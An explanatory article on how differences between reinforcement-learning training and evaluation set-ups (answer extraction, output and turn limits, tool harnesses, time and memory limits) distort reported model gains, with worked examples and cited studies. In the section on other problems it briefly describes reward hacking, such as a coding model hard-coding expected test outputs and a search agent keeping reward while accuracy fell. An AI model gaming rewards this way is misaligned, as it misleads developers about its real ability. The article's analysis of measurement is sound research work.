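# How mismatches between training and evaluation environments produce misleading reinforcement-learning results

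## What does a score measure after reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions numerical rewards and adjusting it so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models (programs that write text one token, or word-piece, at a time) use it heavily for mathematics, coding and other work whose results a computer can check. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made this use prominent in late 2024 and early 2025. After training, the developer typically runs the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, and reports the percentage that it solves. A higher percentage can fail to indicate a more able model, because the set-up that produces the reported score often differs from the one that produced the rewards in training.

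### One problem, one training step

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of model training, uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. A training step on that problem goes roughly as follows.

1. The training software sends the model a prompt, which contains the question and an instruction to put the final answer in a box, written `\boxed{}`. The box is a convention from mathematical typesetting.
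2. The model writes a complete attempt, or rollout. It lists the eight primes from 2 to 19, adds them one at a time, and finishes with `\boxed{77}`.
3. A short program, the extractor, searches the text for the box and pulls out 77.
4. The grader compares 77 with the reference answer in the answer key, which is also 77.
5. The match earns a reward of 1. Any other result would earn 0.
6. The training software updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts like this one become more probable. (If the software that generates rollouts and the software that computes updates disagree about token probabilities, that is a trainer-sampler mismatch, a different fault from any gap between training and evaluation.)

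Lambert calls this kind of reward a verifiable reward. A checking function returns a positive number for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so no second model has to judge how good the answer looks. For programming problems, the check is often a set of unit tests. One test might require a function that computes Fibonacci numbers to return 55 for the tenth. Training can repeat the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

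A reward of 1 means little by itself, since the problem may have been easy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), therefore has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), one practitioner's account of training runs on small hardware, defines an attempt's "advantage" as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four attempts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each correct attempt and −1 for each wrong one. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, with a cap on how far a single step can go.

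If all attempts at a problem earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is why developers care about difficulty. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks. Several said that a task is worth training on only if the model succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time.

The reward depends only on the extracted answer. Suppose one of the four attempts adds the primes correctly and ends with "so the total is 77" but doesn't box the answer. A strict extractor finds nothing, so the attempt gets a reward of 0 and the update makes it less likely, just as it would if the answer were wrong. Over thousands of attempts, these updates train the model both to do arithmetic and to box its answers. They also reinforce anything else that raises the reward during training, such as calling a particular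 tool or keeping the solution under a length limit.

### The parts of an environment

People in the field use "environment" loosely. Barber and Denain apply it to the actions available to the model and the surroundings in which those actions take effect, and they count the prompt and the grader as parts of the task. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts a public collection of environments for training and evaluation, defines an environment as a set of tasks plus a harness, the program in which the model runs. The most useful definition for understanding a score is the widest one, in which the environment is everything around the model that turns its behaviour into a score.

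The table below compares a training environment with an evaluation environment for the prime-number problem. All the details are invented, but none is unusual.

| Part | Training | Evaluation | How a sound attempt can lose credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instruction to box the answer | No instruction about format | The answer sits in a sentence that the extractor misreads |
| Tools | Python interpreter | None | A model used to running code has to add by hand |
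| Limits | 8,000 tokens of output | 500 tokens of output | The text stops before the answer |
| Answer extraction | Contents of the last box | Last number in the text | "77, the sum of 8 primes" yields 8 |
| Answer key | 77 | 78, because its author counted 1 as a prime | 77 counts as wrong |
| Grader | Compares numerical values | Compares characters | "77.0" fails against "77" |

The same attempt by the same model can score 1 in the training environment and 0 in the evaluation environment. A mismatch is a difference between the two environments that changes the score in this way.

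The harness can change a score enormously. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture that treats a score as a property of the whole system, Lambert cites a result from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. On one of its puzzle environments, the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. Lambert presents this as the extreme case, and an ordinary change of prompt is unlikely to have anything like this effect. But anyone who evaluates an agent (a model that works through tools over many steps) is evaluating the harness and the model together, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

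### Scores, gains and distortion

A score therefore belongs to a pair, and it helps to write it that way. Let S(model, environment) be the percentage of problems that a given model solves in a given environment, averaged over enough runs for luck to cancel out. (Luck is not negligible: Lambert reports that repeat runs of the same evaluation had standard deviations of about 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the benchmark.)

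Call the model before training M0 and the model after training M1. Call the training environment T and the evaluation environment V. There are now two gains from the same training:

gain in T = S(M1, T) − S(M0, T)

gain in V = S(M1, V) − S(M0, V)

The distortion, D, is the difference between them:

D = (gain in T) − (gain in V)

To see where D comes from, let c(M) = S(M, T) − S(M, V). This is the cost of the move: the number of points that model M loses when it goes from the training environment to the evaluation environment. Substituting and rearranging gives

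D = c(M1) − c(M0)

If the evaluation environment lowers a model's scores before and after training by the same amount, the measured gain doesn't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises a model's score in the training environment from 40% to 60%, and that both versions score 10 points lower in the evaluation environment. The evaluation then shows 30% before training and 50% after it. Someone who sees only the trained model's scores, 60% in training and 50% in evaluation, may suspect that something has gone wrong, but the measured gain is still 20 points. The gain is distorted only when the change of environment lowers one version's score more than the other's.

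An equal loss here means that both scores fall by the same number of points. If the extractor in V instead loses one in five correct answers at random from each version, the scores become 32% and 48%, the gain shrinks to 16 points, and D is 4. A fault that affects both versions at the same rate scales the gain down but cannot turn it into a loss.

Reinforcement learning gives a specific reason to expect c(M1) and c(M0) to differ. M1 has gone through thousands of updates in T and M0 has gone through none, so M1 has habits that fit T. In V, those habits may lower or raise M1's score. The more thoroughly M1 has adapted to T, the larger the difference between c(M1) and c(M0) can be, in either direction.

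This assumes that S(M0, V) and S(M1, V) come from the same evaluation environment V. Developers sometimes take the baseline, the score before training, from someone else's paper or leaderboard. The difference between the two scores then mixes two evaluation environments and doesn't measure the gain in either. Verma considers this the most common way practitioners fool themselves, and his rule is to run both versions of the model through the same evaluation script.

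### False failure and false success

Distortion can cause two kinds of error. One is a false failure, in which the model improves at the task but its evaluation score stays the same or falls. In a hypothetical example, training teaches a model to check its sums before answering, which makes its solutions longer and raises its score in T from 40% to 60%. The evaluation has a tight output limit, which lowers the untrained model's score by 2 points and the trained model's by 27. The reported score therefore falls from 38% to 33%, D is 25 points, and the developer discards the trained model even though it is better at the task.

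In a false success, the evaluation score rises although the model is little or no better at the task. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the training prompt specifies a boxed answer, the untrained model already boxes its answers, and training raises its score in T only from 60% to 61%. The evaluation prompt does not mention boxes, but the extractor reads only boxed answers. The untrained model boxes half of its correct answers there and scores 30%. Training has made the model box every answer even without the instruction, so the trained model scores 61%. The developer reports a gain of 31 points, but only 1 point comes from better mathematics, and D is −30.

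Real cases are messier, but the sign of a gain can depend on the environment there too. Verma trained a model with 14 billion weights and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. With greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, the score rose 16.7 points, from 10.0% to 26.7%. He recorded this as a success, then repeated the comparison in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. There the score fell 23.6 points, from 45.8% before training to 22.2% after it. Verma now attributes the greedy gain mostly to answer extraction rather than to better reasoning. That gain amounts to only five problems, so the exact figures are less reliable than the reversal, which he supports with several runs in thinking mode. Neither comparison uses scores from the training environment, so the two do not give D. They do show that a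 reported gain means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

The same algebra applies to any two models that share an evaluation. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts how Marius Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, saw a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. The transcripts showed that the newer model tended to add a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This happened to avoid a defect in the shared harness, so the defect mainly hurt the older model's score. Once he fixed it, much of the lead disappeared.

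### When the two gains differ for real reasons

A large D may mean that the model learned something narrow rather than that the evaluation is at fault. If training consists entirely of sums of primes and the evaluation consists of geometry, a gain in T and none in V accurately reflects what the model learned. Milder cases are common enough to worry people who sell training tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do not transfer as well to other abilities. To distinguish narrow learning from a mismatch, a developer needs all four scores, obtained by running both versions of the model in both environments (a crossed evaluation), preferably on the same unseen problems.

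The causes of a gap between training reward and evaluation score can be hard to separate. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model for long research answers, reports that the versions with the highest training reward did not necessarily do best in evaluation. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers during training, while the benchmarks used various other models as graders, with their own prompts and harnesses. The paper suggests that training may have fitted the answers to GPT-4.1-mini's preferences. It also conjectures that different starting models exploit rewards in different ways, and leaves the question to future work. If the first explanation is right, the gap reflects both a difference between graders and a real change in the model that suits one grader better.

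D = 0 also does not mean that the model has improved at the task. If both environments give credit only for boxed answers and neither prompt mentions the box, a model that learns only to box its answers will raise its score equally in both.

Two other problems can produce similar numbers. Test-set contamination occurs when the test problems, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, so the model can recall the answers. This can happen even when the training and evaluation environments are identical. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task, as when a coding model writes the expected test outputs directly into its program. Verma saw what he considers a case of reward hacking in a search agent, where the evaluation was right but the training reward was misleading. The reward held at 0.50 while the agent's rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to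 19.9%.

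## How can a limit on output length make a better model score worse?

Almost every evaluation of a language model limits the number of tokens in an answer, because a model that never stopped writing would run up unlimited costs. The software truncates any answer that reaches the limit. Models usually reason first and state the result in the last line, so truncation removes the result that the extractor looks for, and the grader marks the attempt wrong even if the reasoning was sound. Limits can also truncate what a tool returns or what the model has to read, but after reinforcement learning the most common problem is truncation of the model's own output.

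Training often makes answers longer, so a model can lose more points to a tight length limit than it gains by improving. This happened in the earlier example of the model that learned to check its sums.

### Why answers grow

Some of the growth is useful, since extra checks and second attempts solve more problems, but some of it is padding. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares two models' answers to a question about which way someone faces after a rotation. The model trained with a correction for length subtracts the full turns and reads off the compass direction, while the one trained with ordinary GRPO repeats itself at length.

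The update formula also affects answer length. As *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the original version of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so each token of a long answer counts for less. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, which pushes the model towards longer wrong answers. Short correct answers get more reinforcement per token than long ones, which pushes the model towards shorter correct answers. Overall, answers get longer where accuracy is low and shorter where it is high. According to the paper, this effect is small in GRPO, where the two forces roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of the whole answer rather than of single tokens.

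Output limits vary widely between projects. *PAEC* (2026) capped training answers at 3,072 tokens to save computing power, and about a tenth of the answers reached the cap at the start. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a limit of 28,000 tokens in training and 40,960 in the evaluation of one model. A tighter limit in evaluation is an obvious mismatch, but even an identical limit can hide an improvement if the trained model writes longer answers that no longer fit.

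### The arithmetic of truncation

Let t be the share of answers that the limit truncates, and a the accuracy of the answers that finish. If every truncated answer counts as wrong, then

score = (1 − t) × a

In an invented example, the limit truncates 5% of a model's answers before training, and 60% of the finished ones are correct. After training, the limit truncates 30%, and 75% of the finished ones are correct.

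before: 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%

after: 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%

The score has fallen by 4.5 points, although the model now gets three quarters of its finished answers right.

Reporting the 60% and the 75% instead, as a gain of 15 points, would also be misleading, because hard problems tend to take longer and so the limit removes more of them. Suppose a test has 50 easy problems, of which a model can solve 45, and 50 hard ones, of which it can solve 15. Its accuracy is 60%. Its answers to hard problems then become wordier but no better, and 30 of them hit the limit, with right and wrong answers equally affected. The finished answers are the 50 easy ones (45 correct) and 20 hard ones (6 correct). Their accuracy is 51 out of 70, or 73%, which is 13 points higher even though the model is no better at solving the problems.

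What a developer would like to know is the score without any limit. That depends on a third number, b, the share of truncated answers that would have turned out correct:

unlimited score = (1 − t) × a + t × b

Nobody has observed b, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the unlimited score lies between the reported score and the reported score plus t. In the invented case, that range is 57% to 62% for the untrained model and 52.5% to 82.5% for the trained one. Training may have lowered the score by up to 9.5 points (52.5 − 62) or raised it by up to 25.5 (82.5 − 57), so the evaluation doesn't establish whether training helped or hurt. If the trained model would have got at least 32% of its truncated answers right, it is the better model even if the untrained one would have got all of its truncated answers right. The trained model is worse if it would have got fewer than 15% right, even if the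 untrained one would have got none.

All this assumes that the answer comes last, but some responses give it earlier. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, studied how to choose the cheapest model able to answer a question, without using reinforcement learning. They allowed 256 tokens per response on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and this limit truncated 65% of responses. Their parser still found an answer letter in 88 to 95% of all responses, depending on the model, so most of the truncated ones had already named a letter. When truncated responses can earn credit, the simple formula puts the score too low, and adding all of t to the reported score gives an upper bound that is higher than necessary.

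### An effective method that looked destructive

The clearest published case comes from supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate selected text without any reward, rather than from reinforcement learning. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can improve by training on its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, for three rounds of 256 problems each. One arm, following an older method called STaR, trained on the model's own answers that matched the answer key. Another trained on answers that agreed with a majority vote among eight attempts. For comparison, a distillation arm trained on correct answers written by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI.

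The main test had 1,163 mathematics problems, chosen so that the untrained model succeeded on about half of its attempts. At each checkpoint (a saved version of the model during training), the model attempted every problem 128 times. Xu and colleagues then counted the problems that had gone from unsolved to solved ("learned") and from solved to unsolved ("corrupted"). They put an untrained copy through the same procedure as a frozen control, to see how many problems switch between solved and unsolved by chance.

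Distillation was the worst of the three on these counts. It corrupted 177 problems and taught the model 161, whereas STaR corrupted 106 and taught 149, and the majority vote corrupted 88 and taught 145. Mean accuracy under distillation rose from 55.0% to 61.0% after one round but fell to 54.6% by the third.

The apparent damage from distillation may have come from truncation instead. The share of truncated answers rose from 16.5% to 65.3% in the distillation arm, while it stayed between about 12% and 17% in the other two arms. The distilled model had picked up its teacher's wordy style and was hitting the limit of 2,048 tokens. Among finished answers, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5% with distillation and from 65.5% to 70.2% with STaR. Xu and colleagues conclude that distillation, which had looked like the most destructive method, was the most effective one they tested, and they exclude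 its corruption counts from their analysis.

The 84.5% probably makes distillation look better than it is, because the answers that still fit within 2,048 tokens are likely to be for the easier problems. The figures also don't fit the formula. If every truncated answer had counted as wrong, an arm with 65.3% truncation could have scored at most 34.7%, but this arm never scored below 54.6%. Perhaps many answers stated a result, continued until they hit the limit and still got credit. Because of this mismatch, one can't use these numbers to work out how many points were lost to the limit.

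A second test in the same paper, on 60 recent AIME problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, gives better evidence that distillation worked. In the first of three distillation runs, accuracy rose from 18.0% to 31.0% even though the truncated share rose from 4.2% to 53.4%. Without a limit, the untrained model could have scored at most 22.2%, if all its truncated answers had been correct, and the distilled model at least 31.0%, if all of its had been wrong. Distillation therefore raised accuracy by at least 8.8 points in that run. Accuracy in the majority-vote arm changed by between −1.5 and +3.3 points over three runs.

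### When the overruns are the failure

A high truncation rate does not always hide a good model. Xu and colleagues also ran an arm with real reinforcement learning, in which an attempt earned a reward if it agreed with the majority vote. With the harder training problems and the 8,192-token limit, all three runs collapsed, though they used the same problems in the same order and differed only in their random seeds.

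| Run | Measure on AIME | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truncated | 4.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% | 76.4% |
| 1 | Accuracy | 17.6% | 20.8% | 6.4% | 19.2% |
| 2 | Truncated | 4.4% | 100% | stopped | |
| 2 | Accuracy | 17.6% | 0% | stopped | |
| 3 | Truncated | 4.5% | 47.1% | 95.6% | stopped |
| 3 | Accuracy | 18.3% | 29.5% | 9.0% | stopped |

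The models were repeating themselves endlessly. A higher limit would only have produced more repetition, so b is close to 0 for such answers and the low score is fair. The upper bound is still arithmetically valid, but it is unrealistic.

In the third run, accuracy rose by 11 points in the first round, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen no problem. In the next round, the model's performance collapsed even though the majority vote used as its training signal became more accurate, going from 77.9% to 85.1% correct. The warning sign was the share of truncated outputs, which had jumped from 4.5% to 47.1% before the collapse was complete. Xu and colleagues do not blame majority-vote rewards in general. With easier problems and a shorter limit, the same method raised accuracy from 53.0% to 58.3%, and truncation fell from 15.5% to 8.2%.

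### A lead that survived the worst case

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which has a model attempt each problem many times and then trains it to imitate its correct attempts. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, and used the same small sets of computer-generated number puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model has to filter a range of integers by one rule, change the remaining ones by another, and find the median of the results. One training set had only easy puzzles, another had mixed ones, and a "curated" set kept only the mixed puzzles that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed before this training.

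The limit was 4,352 tokens in both training and evaluation. To set it, Chaudhry measured the length that covered 99% of the untrained model's correct answers for each puzzle size, took the largest of these lengths (3,478 tokens), added a quarter and rounded up. This is a reasonable procedure, but it fits the limit to the model as it was before training. The models trained with GRPO went on to write longer answers. Averaging the loss over each answer's own tokens can't explain this growth, because these runs used a version of the loss that gives every token equal weight.

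The table gives each trained model's average over three runs. Each range goes from the reported score to that score plus the truncated share.

| Model | Test score | Truncated | Range | Score on harder puzzles | Truncated | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.3% | 4.3% | 67.3–71.6 | 25.0% | 13.0% | 25.0–38.0 |
| Rejection sampling, easy | 65.9% | 2.4% | 65.9–68.3 | 25.5% | 10.5% | 25.5–36.0 |
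| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 3.0% | 74.3–77.3 | 33.8% | 26.2% | 33.8–60.0 |
| Rejection sampling, mixed | 69.6% | 2.0% | 69.6–71.6 | 27.3% | 12.2% | 27.3–39.5 |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 8.7% | 78.8–87.5 | 30.8% | 47.5% | 30.8–78.3 |
| Rejection sampling, curated | 66.9% | 3.1% | 66.9–70.0 | 28.5% | 14.8% | 28.5–43.3 |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 7.6% | 77.8–85.4 | 31.5% | 34.8% | 31.5–66.3 |

On the ordinary test, GRPO led by 10.9 points with the curated puzzles. Chaudhry then assumed the worst case for GRPO, that all of its truncated answers were wrong and all of its rival's truncated answers were right. The lead shrank to 7.8 points (77.8 − 70.0). It shrank from 8.4 to 6.0 points with the easy puzzles and from 9.2 to 7.2 with the mixed ones. Truncation therefore cannot fully account for these leads. However, they come from one family of puzzles and one small model, and Chaudhry defined the bounds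 only after seeing the test results.

The harder puzzles use wider ranges of integers and more steps than anything in training. GRPO scored higher on them too, by 3.0 points with the curated set, but by the same calculation the true difference could be anywhere from −11.8 to +37.8 points. The possible range includes zero for every comparison on these puzzles, so Chaudhry seems right to draw no conclusion from them.

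Chaudhry later retested four of the models, including both trained on the curated set, without retraining them and with a limit of 8,704 tokens, twice the original. GRPO's lead with the curated set widened from 10.9 to 15.0 points on the ordinary test and from 3.0 to 11.5 on the harder puzzles, so the old limit had been hiding part of its advantage. The new limit still truncated between 11% and 31% of the GRPO model's answers to the harder puzzles.

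### Should training ignore truncated attempts?

Training also has a length limit, and developers disagree about how to treat rollouts that are truncated when they reach it. They usually give these rollouts a reward of 0 or a penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance, argues that this adds noise to the reward, because sound reasoning can be penalized just for being long. In its experiments, leaving truncated rollouts out of the update, a method called overlong filtering, made training more stable and raised accuracy on AIME.

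Suppose a model makes four attempts at one problem, of which two are correct, one is wrong and one is truncated at the length limit. If the truncated attempt gets a reward of 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update makes that attempt less likely. Filtering sets its advantage to 0, so the update doesn't push its likelihood up or down.

The blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, regards filtering out overlong rollouts as a serious mistake. Without a penalty for exceeding the limit, the model has no incentive to stay within it, and the evaluation doesn't filter out overlong answers. In the invented example from earlier, the evaluation score falls from 57% to 52.5%. If the training software also leaves filtered rollouts out of the average reward it plots, the developer sees that average rise from 60% to 75%.

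A further objection is that the filter usually acts after the software has computed the advantages, so the truncated attempt still lowers the group average against which the others are judged. If the software had used only the three finished attempts, the advantages would have been about +0.7, +0.7 and −1.4. Including the truncated attempt reinforces the correct attempts more strongly and penalizes the wrong one less. *Video-o3* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about long videos, uses this order for attempts that exceed its limits on turns or length.

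Experiments on code-writing models in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) support part of the complaint. The more truncated rollouts the training ignored, the faster answers grew towards the limit, and ignoring 30% of them had nearly the same effect on growth as ignoring them all. When training ignored them all, performance rose quickly and then declined. A conditional filter gave the highest final performance, ahead of both ignoring every truncated rollout and punishing every one. The filter ignored a truncated rollout only if the rollout met other requirements, such as being free of repetition.

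kalomaze's other evidence is weaker. The documentation of verl, a widely used training library, states that most of the DAPO experiments, including the best one, ran without the filter. That casts doubt on the need for it but doesn't show harm. The post also points to Open-R1, a Hugging Face project that used filtering and found rewards rising while evaluation scores fell. The project's members traced the problem to small batches, and kalomaze doubts their explanation but admits that too many other things varied to prove that filtering was to blame.

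Keeping truncated rollouts in the update doesn't guarantee short answers. Chaudhry kept them and gave them a reward of 0, but truncation still rose during GRPO training on two of the three puzzle sets. A strict training limit can also favour the wrong method. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compares GRPO with SDPO, a self-distillation method that produces shorter answers. Under a training limit of 4,096 tokens, SDPO's training scores rose faster at first, probably because more of its answers finished. GRPO caught up in training and did better on two sets of competition problems.

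*DAPO* offers a length-dependent penalty as a compromise, and kalomaze accepts this penalty because it gives the model a reason to be brief. The riskiest combination is complete filtering in training with a strict limit in evaluation.

### Reporting a score with its limit

The easiest precaution is to record the share of truncated answers alongside the score at every checkpoint. This needs no extra runs, because the software already detects whether each answer ended by itself. If the share changes a lot, the last lines of some truncated answers can help explain why. They may show that the model was still reasoning, was repeating itself, or had finished its answer but didn't stop. Chaudhry had the last problem early on, when the first version of the rejection-sampling recipe didn't train the token that ends an answer. Truncation on the validation problems rose to 36% before the recipe was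 corrected and the run restarted.

Garg and Sagtani recommend limits that truncate fewer than 5% of answers, and Chaudhry flags any run that truncates more than 5% on the ordinary test. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the score without a limit can lie anywhere in a range as wide as the truncated share, so truncating 5% of answers leaves up to 5 points of doubt. That hardly matters for a gain of 20 points, but it can decide the sign of a gain of 3. In Chaudhry's study, rejection sampling did 2.7 points worse with curated puzzles than with mixed ones. Both arms truncated well under 5% of answers, yet the bounds on the difference still ran from −4.7 to +0.4 points.

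A plot of score against output limit is more informative than a score at a single limit. A developer can generate answers once with a generous limit, cut the saved texts at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and grade each version, provided that the prompt doesn't tell the model how much room it has. If a model's curve is flat around the limit in use, truncation is barely lowering its score. If the curve is still climbing, the score reflects the limit as well as the model's ability. The curves for the untrained and trained models may cross, which would mean that training helps above a certain length and hurts below it.

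Where longer runs are too expensive, the bounds need only the two scores, S0 before training and S1 after it, and the two truncated shares, t0 and t1:

smallest possible gain = S1 − (S0 + t0)

largest possible gain = (S1 + t1) − S0

If both have the same sign, truncation cannot have reversed the result, though chance still could have. If the signs differ, the developer needs to test with a higher limit before claiming that the model would score better or worse without a limit.

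However, the score under a limit is the relevant one when the model will be used under that same limit. If a product allows 2,000 tokens per answer and a model needs 6,000, its users will get unfinished answers.

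## What happens when the tools at evaluation differ from those in training?

An agent gets all its information about a task through its harness. In each turn of a coding task, the harness sends the model a prompt that describes the available tools, and the model writes a call, for example to run a project's tests. A parser finds the call in the model's text. The harness then executes it in a sandbox, an isolated computer set up for the task, and returns the output to the model, often shortened. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on turns or time.

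A trained model has adapted to the details of its training tools, so changing one of those details in evaluation can lower its score without lowering the untrained model's. You can often find the cause in the transcript, which records every tool call and result.

### Missing tools and unreadable calls

A model that trained with a Python interpreter may keep calling it when the evaluation doesn't provide one. Some harnesses return an error such as "unknown tool", and the model may try several more times before working without the tool. Others treat the unrecognised call as the model's final message and send the attempt to the grader without an answer. The transcript contains either repeated rejected calls or a final call that never ran. A renamed tool leaves the same traces. An extra tool is harder to spot because no call fails. The model may ignore the tool because using it never earned a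 reward in training, or may find a shortcut through it that training didn't offer.

A change in the format of calls does more damage, since it can affect every call. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports a run in which all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn. From the scores alone, the model would have seemed unable to use tools, but the team read the transcripts and found a parser that was incompatible with the model's calls.

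Verma lists three things that have to match between training and later use: the syntax of the tool calls, the chat template (the rule that lays out a conversation as a single text for the model), and the weights. Lightweight training methods often store their changes in a small add-on to the original weights, and if the developer forgets to merge the two, the model that runs is not the trained one. Verma doesn't measure how much damage these mismatches do. He recommends sending one real request through the whole system and checking that the call executes, because an evaluation that uses the training parser won't reveal a fault in the production parser.

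The program that runs the model can also break its tool calls. Lambert cites the case of Kimi K2 running on vLLM, a widely used program of this kind. Three bugs kept the share of successful tool calls below 20%. Fixing them raised it to 99.9% with the same model weights.

The wording of a tool's description seems to matter much less. Verma tried several descriptions of a search tool on a model without retraining it, and the best one raised accuracy by about 1 point on average, with larger swings on individual datasets. In a separate run, he rewrote the description and trained the model for another 650 steps. Validation scores improved strongly, but the extra training may explain part of the gain.

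### A test log that loses its last lines

Harnesses shorten long tool results because the model can only take in a limited amount of text. The following case is invented.

1. In training, the harness passes on up to 20,000 characters of each result. The agent learns to run all of a project's tests and read the log to the end, where the error message usually is.
2. In evaluation, the agent has to repair a calendar program. It runs the tests, which produce a log of 18,400 characters. The last 300 explain that a function returned 1 March where the test expected 29 February, and give the file and line.
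3. The evaluation harness passes on only the first 2,000 characters. They contain the test program's settings and a list of tests that passed.
4. The agent sees no error, so it runs the same command again and gets the same 2,000 characters.
5. It then edits a function that looks suspicious, or submits the program unchanged. The grader's tests fail and the attempt scores 0.

Suppose the evaluation has 100 tasks like this, 40 with logs short enough to fit within the limit and 60 with longer logs. Before training, the model usually reads only the last few lines of a log, so the limit doesn't affect its results. It solves 12 of the short-log tasks and 18 of the long-log tasks. Training teaches it to read whole logs, which helps when several tests fail for different reasons. With the training harness, it now solves 20 of the short-log tasks and 30 of the long-log tasks.

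| | Training limit (20,000) | Evaluation limit (2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 12 + 18 = 30% | 12 + 18 = 30% |
| Trained model | 20 + 30 = 50% | 20 + 6 = 26% |
| Gain | +20 points | −4 points |

With the short limit, the trained model solves only 6 of the long-log tasks. This distorts the result by 24 points, enough to make a large improvement look like a small loss.

A developer could recognise this fault by repeated calls with identical results and by edits the agent made before it had seen any error message. Most harnesses also insert a note where they shorten a result. If the harness had kept the end of the log instead of the beginning, the agent would have seen this error but could have missed one near the top. A higher limit than in training can also cause trouble, because long results fill the model's context window sooner and leave less room for later turns.

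### Too few turns

Some questions need a chain of searches. To find out where a film's director was born, an agent has to look up the director and then search for the birthplace. Verma's search agent was failing on such questions because his harness allowed too few turns. When he raised the limit to four, accuracy on them rose by about 15 points. He attributes this to the limit alone and believes the model already knew how to do the task. But he made the change in a resumed training run and didn't test one fixed model under both limits, so further training may have contributed. His runs were also small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. A transcript that ends with a search or its results and contains no answer is a sign that the agent ran out of turns.

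Like answers, attempts can grow longer during training until they exceed a limit that suited the untrained model. In one run that Du and colleagues report, the average attempt grew from 46.6 to 83.1 turns, while the text per turn grew by only 17%.

A step limit at evaluation can also make a gain from training look larger than it is. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks, after which the median number of steps Kimi K2.7 Code took on the benchmark DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98. If an evaluation had stopped every attempt after 100 steps, it would have cut off at least half of the original model's attempts and at most half of the trained model's.

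### Five times as long on Terminal-Bench 2

How much an agent can do within a time limit also depends on how fast the computers run. A slow server leaves the agent fewer turns even if its behaviour doesn't change. When time runs out, the transcript typically stops in the middle of a command or between two sensible steps, and the grader checks whatever work exists at that point.

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a terminal. In a talk summarized in hamel.dev's *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model*, Will Brown and Florian Brand of Prime Intellect gave an example from the benchmark's second version, in which multiplying the time limits by five raised a score from 46.3% to 60.97%. The summary doesn't name the model or give the number of runs. A slide in Lambert's lecture, credited to Brand, shows gains of 6 to 15 points for GPT-5.2 with limits three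 to five times as long. These are probably the same experiments, since the 14.67-point gain in the talk is near the top of that range, but neither source confirms it.

Nobody trained the model between the two scores, so a developer who compared a score under the longer limits with a borrowed baseline could report a gain of almost 15 points from training that did nothing. The higher score isn't necessarily the right one. Extra time lets an agent finish work that was already on track, but it also makes the test easier by allowing more failed attempts before a successful one.

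For this reason, Terminal-Bench's organisers treat a run with changed time limits as a different test. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) announced that a submission from OpenBlock Labs had seemed to qualify for first place but had used modified limits. The organisers believed the company had acted in good faith and replaced its score with a footnote until it resubmitted.

Terminal-Bench later made its limits much less restrictive. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out occasionally. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Any change to a task's time, memory or processor allowance now counts as a new major version, and developers have to rerun their agents to get comparable scores.

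### Memory and processor limits

Sandbox software typically has two memory settings, the amount it guarantees to a task and the amount at which it shuts the sandbox down. If the two are equal, a brief spike in memory use can end an otherwise successful attempt.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how resource limits affect success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended resources to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

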